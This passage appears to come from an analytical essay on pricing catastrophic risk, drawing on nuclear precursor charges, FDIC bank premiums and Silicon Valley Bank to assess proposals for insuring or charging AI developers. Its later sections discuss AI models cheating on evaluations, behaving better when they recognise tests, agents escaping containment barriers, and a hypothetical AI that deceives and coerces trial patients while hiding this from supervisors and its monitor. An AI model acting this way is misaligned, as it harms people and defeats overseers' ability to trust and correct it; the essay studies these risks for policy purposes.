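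The most serious precursor since the programme's early years occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a large cavity beside it. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling system, parts of which were also faulty. The NRC estimated that these problems together created about a six in a thousand chance of core damage over the year it analysed.

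If a nuclear accident costs $100 billion, a round figure chosen for the example, the method gives these charges:

| Event | Probability of core damage | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Generator under repair, no storm | 12 in 1,000,000 | $1.2 million |
| Smallest significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| Storm with one generator under repair | 3 in 1,000 | $300 million |
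| Davis-Besse | 6 in 1,000 | $600 million |

The charge for Davis-Besse would equal more than 500 years of today's average premium for a site with one reactor. The NRC fined the owner, FirstEnergy, $5.45 million, but FirstEnergy lost about $600 million on repairs and replacement power while the plant was shut for two years. That loss is close to the charge in the table only by coincidence, but it suggests that a large utility could survive a charge of this size. It also shows again that the near-miss was expensive because the plant closed, not because of insurance.

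### What the price leaves out

Core damage does not always cause a public disaster. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building held, and the insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs. If one core-damage accident in ten led to $100 billion of harm and the others to very little, the charge for Davis-Besse should be $60 million instead of $600 million. The NRC can also model containment, but each further step adds uncertainty.

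The charge also depends on somebody finding the fault. The NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of 2001 to inspect its nozzles, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. The company already had a reason to delay the inspection, because a closed reactor earns nothing, and a $600 million charge for whatever the inspection found would have given it another. The charge would work only if the NRC required the inspection, or charged much more for faults that an operator should have found earlier.

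Before the discovery, the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. A premium based on the plant's recent record would presumably have been low while the acid was corroding the steel. The precursor method has the same weakness, because its model includes only the faults that people enter. An insurer can use the method to price a near-miss after someone recognises it, but not to identify which apparently safe plant has a hole in its reactor vessel.

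Charging for both faults and events would count some risks twice. The 12-in-a-million charge for the broken generator already includes the chance that a storm arrives during the repair. If the storm arrives, its charge includes the broken generator again. An insurer could avoid this by charging only for events that could start an accident, but then operators whose faults happened to cause no trouble would pay nothing that year. It could instead charge for each period of extra risk and give a credit if an event follows. Either way, the insurer would need more careful accounts than the NRC needs for its own purposes.

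Charges would still depend partly on luck. In August 2020, a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid, and the NRC estimated the probability of core damage at about eight in 10,000. At $100 billion per core-damage accident, the charge would have been $80 million. A better-protected plant would have had a lower probability in the same storm, and so a lower charge. But the owner had already planned to close the plant that autumn and decided not to restart it after the storm, so a higher premium in later years would have cost it nothing. A charge like this would have to be due immediately or come out of a deposit the operator had already paid.

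The model can also be wrong. In the generator example, multiplying 3% by 3% assumes that the generators fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled backup generators at several reactors, and three reactors melted down. Analysts include some common causes in their models, but a model that omits a cause nobody yet takes seriously will give too low a c, and so too low a charge for the accidents that nobody expects.

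### Why the method works for reactors

The NRC can estimate c because reactor parts fail often enough to study. Operators regularly test their diesel generators and record the failures, so analysts can learn how often a generator fails to start without waiting for a meltdown. Plants have also lost their grid connections many times. Analysts understand the physics that links a loss of cooling to damaged fuel, and can check it against experiments and a few real accidents.

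The whole chain is much less well tested than its parts. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in every 4,000. Models of American plants typically give a lower rate. The difference might mean that the models underestimate the risk, or only that the reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima were more dangerous than the average American one. An insurer that used the models could set its charges several times too high or too low.

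A developer could test the early part of a similar chain for AI. If an agent gets past one barrier during an evaluation, the developer could run the same test thousands of times, with the remaining barriers in place, and count how often the agent reaches the open internet. An insurer could use that result much as the NRC uses the failure rate of a generator. Unlike the storms that threaten a nuclear plant, however, agents become more capable, so the insurer would have to test new agents in case they can defeat a barrier that stopped earlier ones.

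The later part of the chain, from an agent on the internet to human extinction, has no known failure rates and no agreed list of steps. In the first section's example, a $2 billion surcharge per incident implied that one incident in 5,000 would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe. If one expert put the figure at one in 500 and another at one in 50,000, the surcharge would be $20 billion by the first estimate and $200 million by the second. A regulator could use precursor analysis to rank incidents by how many barriers failed and charge more for the worse ones, but would still have to choose between the experts' estimates to set the amounts.

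## Bank examinations and AI evaluations as a basis for premiums

American bank supervisors grade banks for safety, and since 1993 those grades have helped set what each bank pays for deposit insurance. Nuclear insurers also base premiums partly on their inspectors' opinions, but they have had almost no accidents to check those opinions against, while bank supervisors can check their grades against hundreds of bank failures. AI insurers have started to rely on tests too, so the banks' experience is a useful guide to what happens when insurers base premiums on an examiner's judgment instead of losses.

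### Turning a grade into a price

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, currently up to a limit of at least $250,000 each, and banks fund this through premiums. For nearly sixty years every bank paid the same rate, so a bank that took more risk left the others to bear the cost. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to base premiums on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that followed.

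The FDIC set premiums using two measures. One was capital, the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors do. The other was the supervisors' CAMELS rating, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals) and, since 1996, sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, and use their judgment to give the bank an overall score rather than averaging the component scores. The ratings are confidential. The FDIC wanted to use them because examiners learn things that don't appear in a bank's accounts. It included capital because it also wanted a plain number that a weak bank could improve and be rewarded for immediately.

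The table gives the first premiums, in cents per $100 of deposits. The percentages are the share of banks in each group that failed within five years, based on data from 1985 to 2000.

| | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 (0.77%) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Adequately capitalised | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

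The grades separated risky banks from safe ones well, but premiums barely reflected the difference. Banks in the worst group failed 37 times as often as banks in the best group but paid premiums only 35% higher. If each failure had cost the FDIC 10% of the bank's deposits, a fair premium per $100 of deposits would have been about 1.5 cents for the best group and 58 cents for the worst.

The FDIC had two reasons for keeping the range narrow. Its fund was depleted, and it needed money from the banks in the best group because most banks were in it. It also feared that a fair premium would push a weak bank into failure. This concern is related to the judgment-proof problem, since the parties that pose the most danger are often the least able to pay for it. An AI developer short of cash might respond to a high premium by cutting its safety staff.

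### Ten years in which most banks paid nothing

A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalised, highly rated banks whenever its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. The fund had just reached that level, so about 95% of banks paid nothing until the end of 2006. In effect, Congress treated the premium only as a way to fill the fund, though it was also meant to discourage risk.

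The FDIC complained in a 2000 options paper that most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and high premiums when banks were failing. New and fast-growing banks gained the most. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in insured deposits and had never paid a premium.

A charge on AI developers could disappear in the same way if it went into a compensation fund with a target size. A few years without claims would fill the fund and end the charge, even if the risk of an extinction-scale loss had not fallen.

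Congress lifted the ban in 2006, and the FDIC began charging 5 to 7 cents in the safest category and up to 43 cents in the riskiest. In 2011 it introduced scorecards for large banks. A scorecard combines CAMELS ratings with financial measures, such as the share of risky assets, and adds an estimate of what the bank's failure would cost the FDIC. The aim was to charge banks when they took on a risk, before the losses appeared.

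### How early the grades give warning

The FDIC's categories also predicted failures well in the financial crisis. Of the banks in the safest quarter of the best category between 2007 and 2012, 0.51% failed within five years, compared with 60.6% in the worst category. But banks in the worst category were already short of capital and examiners had rated them 4 or 5, so many were close to failure when the FDIC classified them. A premium meant to change a bank's conduct has to rise years earlier.

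Early warnings were much less reliable. When the FDIC revised its formula for small banks in 2016, it tested the old and new versions with an accuracy ratio. The ratio is 0 if a formula does no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every bank that later fails as riskier than every bank that survives. Garnett and colleagues report that the old formula scored 0.94 on the three years after 2010, when the crisis was well under way, but only 0.35 on the three years after 2006. The new formula would have scored 0.70 on the earlier period, but that score partly reflects hindsight because the FDIC had fitted the formula to many of the same failures.

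Very few large banks failed in the financial crisis, so the FDIC chose the measures in its scorecard mainly by how well they would have predicted its own experts' ranking of the banks at the end of 2009. It also checked the measures against actual failures and bailouts and got broadly similar results. An insurer of AI developers could also choose measures by how well they predict experts' rankings, but it could not check them against actual catastrophes because there have been none.

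The best evidence that premiums changed banks' behavior comes from another reform in 2011, when the FDIC began charging on nearly all of a bank's liabilities instead of only its domestic deposits. Banks could no longer avoid premiums by borrowing in wholesale markets. According to a Bank for International Settlements study that Garnett and colleagues cite, US-chartered banks, especially large ones, then moved from wholesale funding to deposits. The American branches of foreign banks, which the reform did not affect, did not. That comparison is fairly convincing evidence that banks respond to which liabilities the FDIC charges for, though other new rules arrived in the same period, and it doesn't show that the fear of a worse rating made any bank more careful.

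### The ratings of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $50 billion of assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose sharply in 2022. By December, SVB had $15.2 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against $15.5 billion of capital.

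On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank.

According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), examiners gave the bank an overall rating of 2 and a liquidity rating of 1, the best possible, in reports issued in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They began the next review in September 2021 but did not send the ratings until August 2022, when they lowered the overall rating to 3 and liquidity to 2. They left the market risk rating at 2. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that in January 2023, two months before the bank failed, staff noted that the market risk rating would go down.

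Another case besides SVB is First Republic Bank, which kept an overall CAMELS rating of 2 from 2018 until it failed in May 2023, according to Reg Report's *First Republic Bank had CAMELS composite ‘2’ rating throughout four years* (2023). Examiners had raised its liquidity rating to 1 in 2021, although it relied on uninsured deposits, as SVB did.

SVB's premium is not public, and large banks no longer have premium classes. Under the nine groups in the table, SVB would have been in the best one until August 2022, because its capital was also well above the requirement. Even at the end of 2022, SVB Financial Group reported a leverage ratio of 7.96% for the bank, and the table required only 5% for a bank to count as well capitalised. Under the 1996 to 2006 rules, SVB would have paid nothing for most of its period of rapid growth.

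Kupiec (2023), a former FDIC official, told the Senate in *Supervisory lessons from the SVB Failure* that the scorecard probably missed the danger as well. Premiums rose for banks that relied heavily on brokered deposits, but SVB's deposits came directly from customers. Owning bonds that are easy to sell improved a bank's score, and SVB had plenty. The scorecard was also unlikely to predict a costly failure for the FDIC, which does not normally repay uninsured deposits. Kupiec inferred this from the formula, and he is a severe critic of the supervisors, but the ratings SVB received make it plausible.

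The size of the premium was a smaller problem. The FDIC's basic rates for large banks ran from 3 to 30 cents per $100. If it charged SVB on $190 billion, the premium would have been between $57 million and $570 million a year. A year's premium at the top rate would have covered less than 4% of the $16.1 billion that the FDIC expected in May 2023 to lose on SVB. But an extra $500 million a year might well have got the board's attention, if the examiners' verdict and the scorecard had led the FDIC to charge it.

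Kupiec points out that SVB's quarterly public reports showed its bond losses and uninsured deposits, so examiners had this information. They criticised the bank mostly for its procedures. For example, they wanted it to divide depositors into finer groups when it modelled a run, but in the actual run nearly all the large depositors did the same thing. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Examiners of an AI developer could make the same mistake if they graded its written safety procedures without checking whether those procedures would stop an agent.

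### Who paid for the failure

The government protected all depositors, including uninsured ones, at both SVB and Signature Bank, which failed soon after SVB. By March 2024 the FDIC put the loss on the two banks at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. The law required the FDIC to recover that part from other banks through a special assessment.

The FDIC based its special assessment on each bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. Bankregblog's *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment* reported an annual rate of about 13.4 cents per $100, with the first $5 billion exempt. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would owe about $134 million a year. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Recouping Losses*, Chopra supported the assessment because it made the largest banks bear most of the cost and exempted community banks. When the FDIC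 first proposed it, Politico Pro's *How big banks would pay for SVB and Signature failures* reported that an estimated 113 banks would pay.

As with the nuclear industry's retrospective premium, the surviving banks paid for the failures of others. The FDIC based the charge on deposits from before the run, so a bank could not reduce its bill by becoming safer later, though it might take fewer uninsured deposits if it expected a similar charge next time. Some banks revised the figures they had reported, which lowered the total on which the FDIC could base its charge. The revisions may have been correct, but banks evidently had more reason to check the figures once money depended on them.

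### What insurers of AI test

Insurers of AI have few past claims to use, so they look at the system itself. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2026, says that insurers often base AI policies on simulation tests of how likely errors are. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, according to a company spokesman. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures, and that underwriters at the insurer Beazley require customers to answer set questions about how they govern their AI.

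The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and wants to combine standards and audits with insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that this will let insurers price risk accurately and help customers become more secure. Two of them founded AIUC and the third consults for it. Their evidence is the history of fire and motor insurance, not data on insurance claims involving AI.

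An insurer could test a mortgage tool fairly easily by running it on 10,000 old applications whose correct outcomes are known. If the tool gets 2% of them wrong, its true error rate for similar applications is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, which is precise enough to set a premium.

Rare disasters are much harder to assess. If an agent does nothing dangerous in 10,000 independent test runs, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 3 in 10,000. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have up to about 300 dangerous runs a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

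Insurers will learn first about the losses that happen most often. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents and that lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little reason to test for much larger losses. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's controls, but CSIS warns that insurers cannot see whether the controls their customers describe exist.

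### Whether a test result is steady enough to bill on

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

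The table shows what a developer would pay under two invented tariffs.

| Time horizon | $1 million per hour | $10 million per doubling above one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | $11 million | $35 million |
| 71 hours | $71 million | $61 million |
| 270 hours | $270 million | $81 million |

The premium for the same model varies by a factor of 24 under the first tariff and by a little over two under the second. An insurer can therefore reduce this variation by choosing a formula that is less sensitive to the score, but the premium then also changes less when the model really changes.

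The scoring rule can also create a bad incentive. If an evaluator counts cheating as failure, a model that cheats more often gets a shorter time horizon and so a lower premium. An insurer that cared about conduct would do better to charge for the cheating itself. Time horizon also measures a model's capability rather than how carefully the developer controls it. Like the old nuclear indemnity fee, a premium based on time horizon might discourage developers from building more capable models, but it would not reward better containment.

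Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose during a single training run. This matters for a premium if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of tests it recognises, m its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and t its rate when it does. The evaluator measures

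(1 − a)m + at.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not detect a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it detects 20% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. If further training raises detection to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The insurer would cut the premium even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not detect a test.

An evaluator who knew a and t could calculate m, but the estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in t as a rises. When the model recognises 95% of tests, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate t becomes an error of twenty points in the estimate of m. Researchers also usually judge awareness from a model's written reasoning, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without writing that down.

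### Training for the test

A developer whose premium depends on its test results can lower that premium with an equivalent of the cheap filter described in the first section. It could train the model on tasks like those in the test, or try several versions and submit the one that happens to score best. Neither requires deliberate cheating, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will tend to pick changes that help with the test, whether or not they help elsewhere.

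When the FDIC chose the financial ratios for its 2007 premiums, it left out the money banks set aside for bad loans, because charging for those reserves would have encouraged banks to set aside less and weakened them. Similarly, an insurer shouldn't charge an AI developer more for finding faults in its own models, or for publishing a model's reasoning where others can spot misbehaviour.

Unannounced tests would be harder to prepare for. An insurer could mix its tests with an agent's ordinary work, or replay real tasks with one added chance to do something dangerous. But a test of dangerous behaviour needs barriers to prevent real harm, and a capable model may notice them. The insurer would also need results quickly. The review that lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating took eleven months, long enough for an AI developer to replace the model under test.

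Outside evaluators would at least take the choice of tests away from the developer. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify what companies claim about their AI. But an evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient. An insurer has more reason to be strict because it pays the claims, but only up to its policy limit, and it also wants to sell policies. The field is also small, and Trout and colleagues disclose that Dattani, an AIUC founder, sits on the board of METR, whose tests an insurer might want to use.

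Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were public officials with no insurance to sell, yet they gave its liquidity the top rating. Independence removes one cause of wrong ratings, but examiners also have to ask the right questions.

### Charging for what the tests cannot rule out

An insurer could also charge for uncertainty by basing the premium on the worst result the evidence allows instead of the best estimate. The FDIC has done something similar with new banks. From 2007, a bank less than five years old in the safest category paid that category's highest rate, however good its ratios were, because new banks fail more often than established ones.

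An insurer could base the premium for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 270-hour figure until the developer stopped the model from cheating or helped the evaluators determine the model's score. With this approach, more cheating would no longer lower a developer's premium.

The same method works for rare behaviour. If the behaviour never appears in n independent test runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. If the insurer charges $10 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of that limit, a developer pays $300 million after 1,000 clean runs, $30 million after 10,000 and $3 million after 100,000. The developer would have a strong reason to pay for more testing.

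Runs that the model recognises as tests should count for less. If they count for nothing, the highest rate becomes

3 / (n(1 − a)).

If the model recognised 90% of 100,000 clean runs as tests, the developer would pay $30 million instead of $3 million. It could save $27 million by making its tests more realistic. But it could also save money by training the model not to mention that it had noticed a test, which would leave the insurer worse informed.

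The insurer would therefore need some evidence that the developer could not easily train away. It could compare test results with a random sample of logs from real use. If agents break rules five times as often in the logs as in the tests, the insurer could multiply the test-based rate by five. That would work for ordinary rule-breaking, which is common enough to appear in a sample. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of success might not misbehave in either the tests or the logs. The insurer could still add a charge for that possibility, but it would base the amount on its own assumptions, so the developer could not reduce the charge by improving its test results.

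## Proposals to charge AI developers before a catastrophe

When tests and logs can't reveal a danger, whoever sets the charge has to estimate it another way. Gabriel Weil would have a jury estimate it after a system has hurt somebody, while Cristian Trout would have experts estimate it before the developer trains the system. Weil and Daniel Reti have also suggested that investors could price the risk. Other writers doubt that private insurers can price it at all.

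### Punitive damages for a narrow escape

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the harm a plaintiff suffered, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue, so the developer owes $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient gets another $20 million in punitive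 damages.

The general formula comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N · (CP/CT) · (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer could expect its conduct to cause.
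- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning the percentage fall in that risk for each 1% by which care reduces the expected injury.
- EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms.

In the example, each patient suffered a hundredth of the harm and the elasticities are all equal, so S is $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

If care that halves the patients' expected harm also halves the catastrophic risk, the elasticity, EP, is 1. If it lowers that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose the same system also sends out wrong bills, which add another $10 million in expected harm. If preventing billing errors doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk, their elasticity is 0. With an elasticity of 1 for the coerced patients, the average is 0.5. The patients then have half the expected harm and twice the average elasticity, so they still get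 the whole $2 billion. The customers with wrong bills get only compensation, so the developer can't reduce its punitive damages by fixing its billing.

Because a jury assesses N for each system, the formula, like the nuclear precursor charge, also rewards care that makes the catastrophe less likely, even if that care doesn't reduce the number of patients hurt.

Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which can be very different. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and each patient would receive $200 million under the formula, or $20 billion in all. Before the trial, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $20 billion, so its expected payment is $2 billion, the correct amount. If the jury divides by the actual $10 million instead, the developer's expected payment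 is only $200 million, a tenth of what it should be. Weil's $20 million per patient is therefore right only if the trial was certain to fail.

### Estimating the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil suggests that evaluators estimate N by considering each possible route to a catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system could disable a country's power grid, a 1% chance that it would if it could, and $1 trillion of damage if it did. That route adds $1 billion to N. The total is a lower bound because evaluators will miss some routes.

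The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought when it trained or deployed the system. Evaluators can use the patients' injuries to decide which routes to examine, but shouldn't raise the probabilities because of them, since nobody knew about the injuries at the time. If the system can tell when it is being tested, the chance that a capable system would act is the hardest figure to measure, and underestimating it tenfold would make the damages ten times too small.

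Someone also has to choose a dollar value for extinction. Weil mentions a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the first section, N for that system is $80 billion, which many developers could not pay.

### Removing the warnings

Weil told Filan he worries that developers might prevent the small cases without making the catastrophe less likely, but his formula offers some protection against this. If a cheap filter lowers the chance of a failed trial from 10% to 1% but N stays at $2 billion, the award for a failed trial rises from $20 billion to $200 billion, so the developer's expected bill is still $2 billion.

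The protection fails when the developer can't pay the larger award. A developer worth $50 billion could pay $20 billion but not $200 billion. With the filter, it faces a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, so its expected bill falls by $1.5 billion, to $500 million, though the filter makes only the patients safer. Weil acknowledges that if the filter prevents every small case, the developer pays no punitive damages.

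The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. An AI developer might similarly move safety engineers from studying whether its models hide their intentions to blocking the failures that bring lawsuits. In some cases a weaker reward, or none, works better. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A regulator could apply this idea by requiring developers to fund a separate research team with no responsibility for preventing incidents.

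The effect depends on how much the tasks compete. Better monitoring of agents might prevent lawsuits and also help researchers find hidden intentions, in which case damages for small cases would encourage both. Weil expects this kind of overlap, though he hasn't measured it.

### A catastrophe without a small case first

Weil doesn't think the scheme needs many lawsuits to work. A developer only has to expect that a dangerous system will probably cause a smaller harm before it causes a catastrophe. If that expectation is strong enough, the developer may take so much care that nobody ever sues.

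Filan objected that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems could be short-sighted. The system in the clinical trial might care only about finishing the trial and not mind getting caught later. Others might try to seize control too early because they expect their developers to retrain them. These are plausible guesses, but a developer who doesn't share them would expect to pay little. Weil conceded that he doesn't know how often near-misses would come before a catastrophe, and said other policies would be necessary if they are rare.

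### Courts and juries

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against a developer that thought its system was safe. Very large awards may also violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be acceptable. In Weil's example, the patients would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. At nine times, the hundred patients would receive a total of $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

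Weil thinks courts probably won't change these rules. He notes that Polinsky and Shavell made a similar economic argument for punitive damages decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. He would prefer legislation, which could remove the malice requirement and warn developers in advance. The warning might help with due process, though he isn't certain it would be enough. Several states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so developers there would not pay the charge through their premiums.

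Jury errors worry him less. A developer decides how careful to be before any trial, based on the average award it expects, so random errors cancel out. But this again assumes the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries award nothing in nine cases out of ten and $20 billion in the tenth. The average is the correct $2 billion, but a developer worth $5 billion expects to lose only $500 million.

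The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Damages would rise with the number of items a case matched. Weil objects that Hanson's formula gives every item equal weight and that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. Weil would accept a simpler formula written into law if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

Trout doubts that punitive damages would make clear to developers which risks to reduce. A developer might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

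### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers before anyone is harmed. A developer would pay an indemnity fee for every training run above a threshold of "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, surveyed regularly, perhaps yearly, would estimate how likely they are. If the experts' answers implied a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $2 billion.

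Trout wants to pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards honest opinions even when nobody can check them. It has five steps:

1. The agency asks a question with a few possible answers, for example whether a model trained with a given amount of compute has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster.
2. Each expert answers and also predicts what share of the experts will choose each answer.
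3. The agency compares the actual share for each answer with the average prediction.
4. Each expert receives a score for their answer, equal to the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. Answers that are more common than predicted earn money, and answers that are less common lose it.
5. Each expert also receives a score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 30% of the experts answer yes. Those who answered yes predicted that 40% would do so, and those who answered no predicted 15%. The average prediction is about 20%, using the geometric average that Prelec's formula requires. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40, and "no" scores about −0.09. If each point is worth $10,000, answering yes earns $4,000 and answering no costs $900, before the payments for accurate predictions.

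The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Experts who consider the risk high therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and those who consider it low expect the same of "no". In the example, the experts who honestly answered "no" lost money, but honesty was still their better choice because they expected to score about 0.05 for an honest "no" and −0.15 for a false "yes".

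This works only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest. A $4,000 payment gives a developer little reason to be honest when its fee could rise by hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout would make the payments much larger, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

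The respondents could also collude. For instance, all the developers could agree to give low estimates to reduce each other's fees. Trout proposes large fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a panel mostly of independent experts. Five developers on a panel of 200 could change the share of "yes" answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. He would also stop participants from surveying experts themselves just beforehand, since the method needs predictions based on private knowledge.

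The fee could be wrong even if the experts are honest and don't collude, because the method compares their answers with each other's rather than with events. If most of them shared a mistaken belief, the fee would reflect it. Trout himself calls for more tests of the method.

Under the proposal, part of the money would go to safety research, allocated by a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, $20 million of it from the government. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. This favours research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

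### A fee on estimated risk or a charge on events

Trout's fee doesn't depend on a warning event. A developer pays it even if its system would show no sign of danger until the catastrophe, and even if its leaders expect the race for advanced AI to end before any lawsuit could be resolved. A developer that can't pay the fee can't train the model. Under Weil's scheme, unless the law also requires insurance, a court finds out that a developer can't pay damages only after the developer has deployed the system.

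But a fee based on experts' estimates gives little reward for care that only the developer can see. Suppose five developers each pay $2 billion because the experts know only how much compute they use. One of them finds a fault in its containment, and repairing the fault would halve the risk from its next model. The repair is worth $1 billion to the public, but if the experts never hear of it, the developer's fee stays the same. If they learn only that the average risk for the five developers has fallen, the fee falls by 10% and the developer saves $200 million.

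If the developer expects to pay $2 billion in charges on recorded events, a repair that halves the number of events would save it the full $1 billion, without it having to convince anyone that the repair worked. This advantage disappears if the repair prevents catastrophes but no smaller events.

Trout says developers could lower their fees by reducing the risks the survey covers. That is true if the experts estimate the risk from each developer separately and can verify that developer's precautions. If they estimate it only for models of a given size, the fee resembles the old nuclear indemnity fee, which was lower for smaller reactors.

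Weil makes a related argument against taxing AI, which is that two systems of the same size can pose very different risks. A government can tax carbon dioxide emissions by weight because every tonne does about the same damage. He thinks a jury that has seen how a system failed will know more about its danger than a regulator did beforehand. But Trout's experts can update their answers every year, while a jury would have nothing to assess until somebody was hurt.

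### Would bond investors price extinction?

Reti and Weil want AI developers to issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the collateral goes towards the losses and investors lose that money.

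Reti and Weil estimate an expected loss of 2% of the bonds' collateral a year. They add four to six times that amount, for a coupon of 10–14%, because investors usually want several times the expected loss for taking a risk they understand poorly. A developer with worse safety practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay more. Reti and Weil claim that this would make both extinction and the disasters the bonds cover less likely.

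However, investors have no reason to demand a higher return for the risk of extinction. In a year when humanity dies out, the bond is worthless, but so is every other investment. Suppose investors can earn 4% on Treasury bills and care only about their average return. Let c be the yearly chance of a covered disaster that wipes out the collateral and e the yearly chance of extinction. The bond is as attractive as the bills if its return r satisfies

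1 + r = 1.04 × (1 − e)/(1 − e − c).

| Chance of a covered disaster | Chance of extinction | Return investors need |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 6.12% |
| 2% | 1% | 6.14% |
| 3% | 0% | 7.22% |

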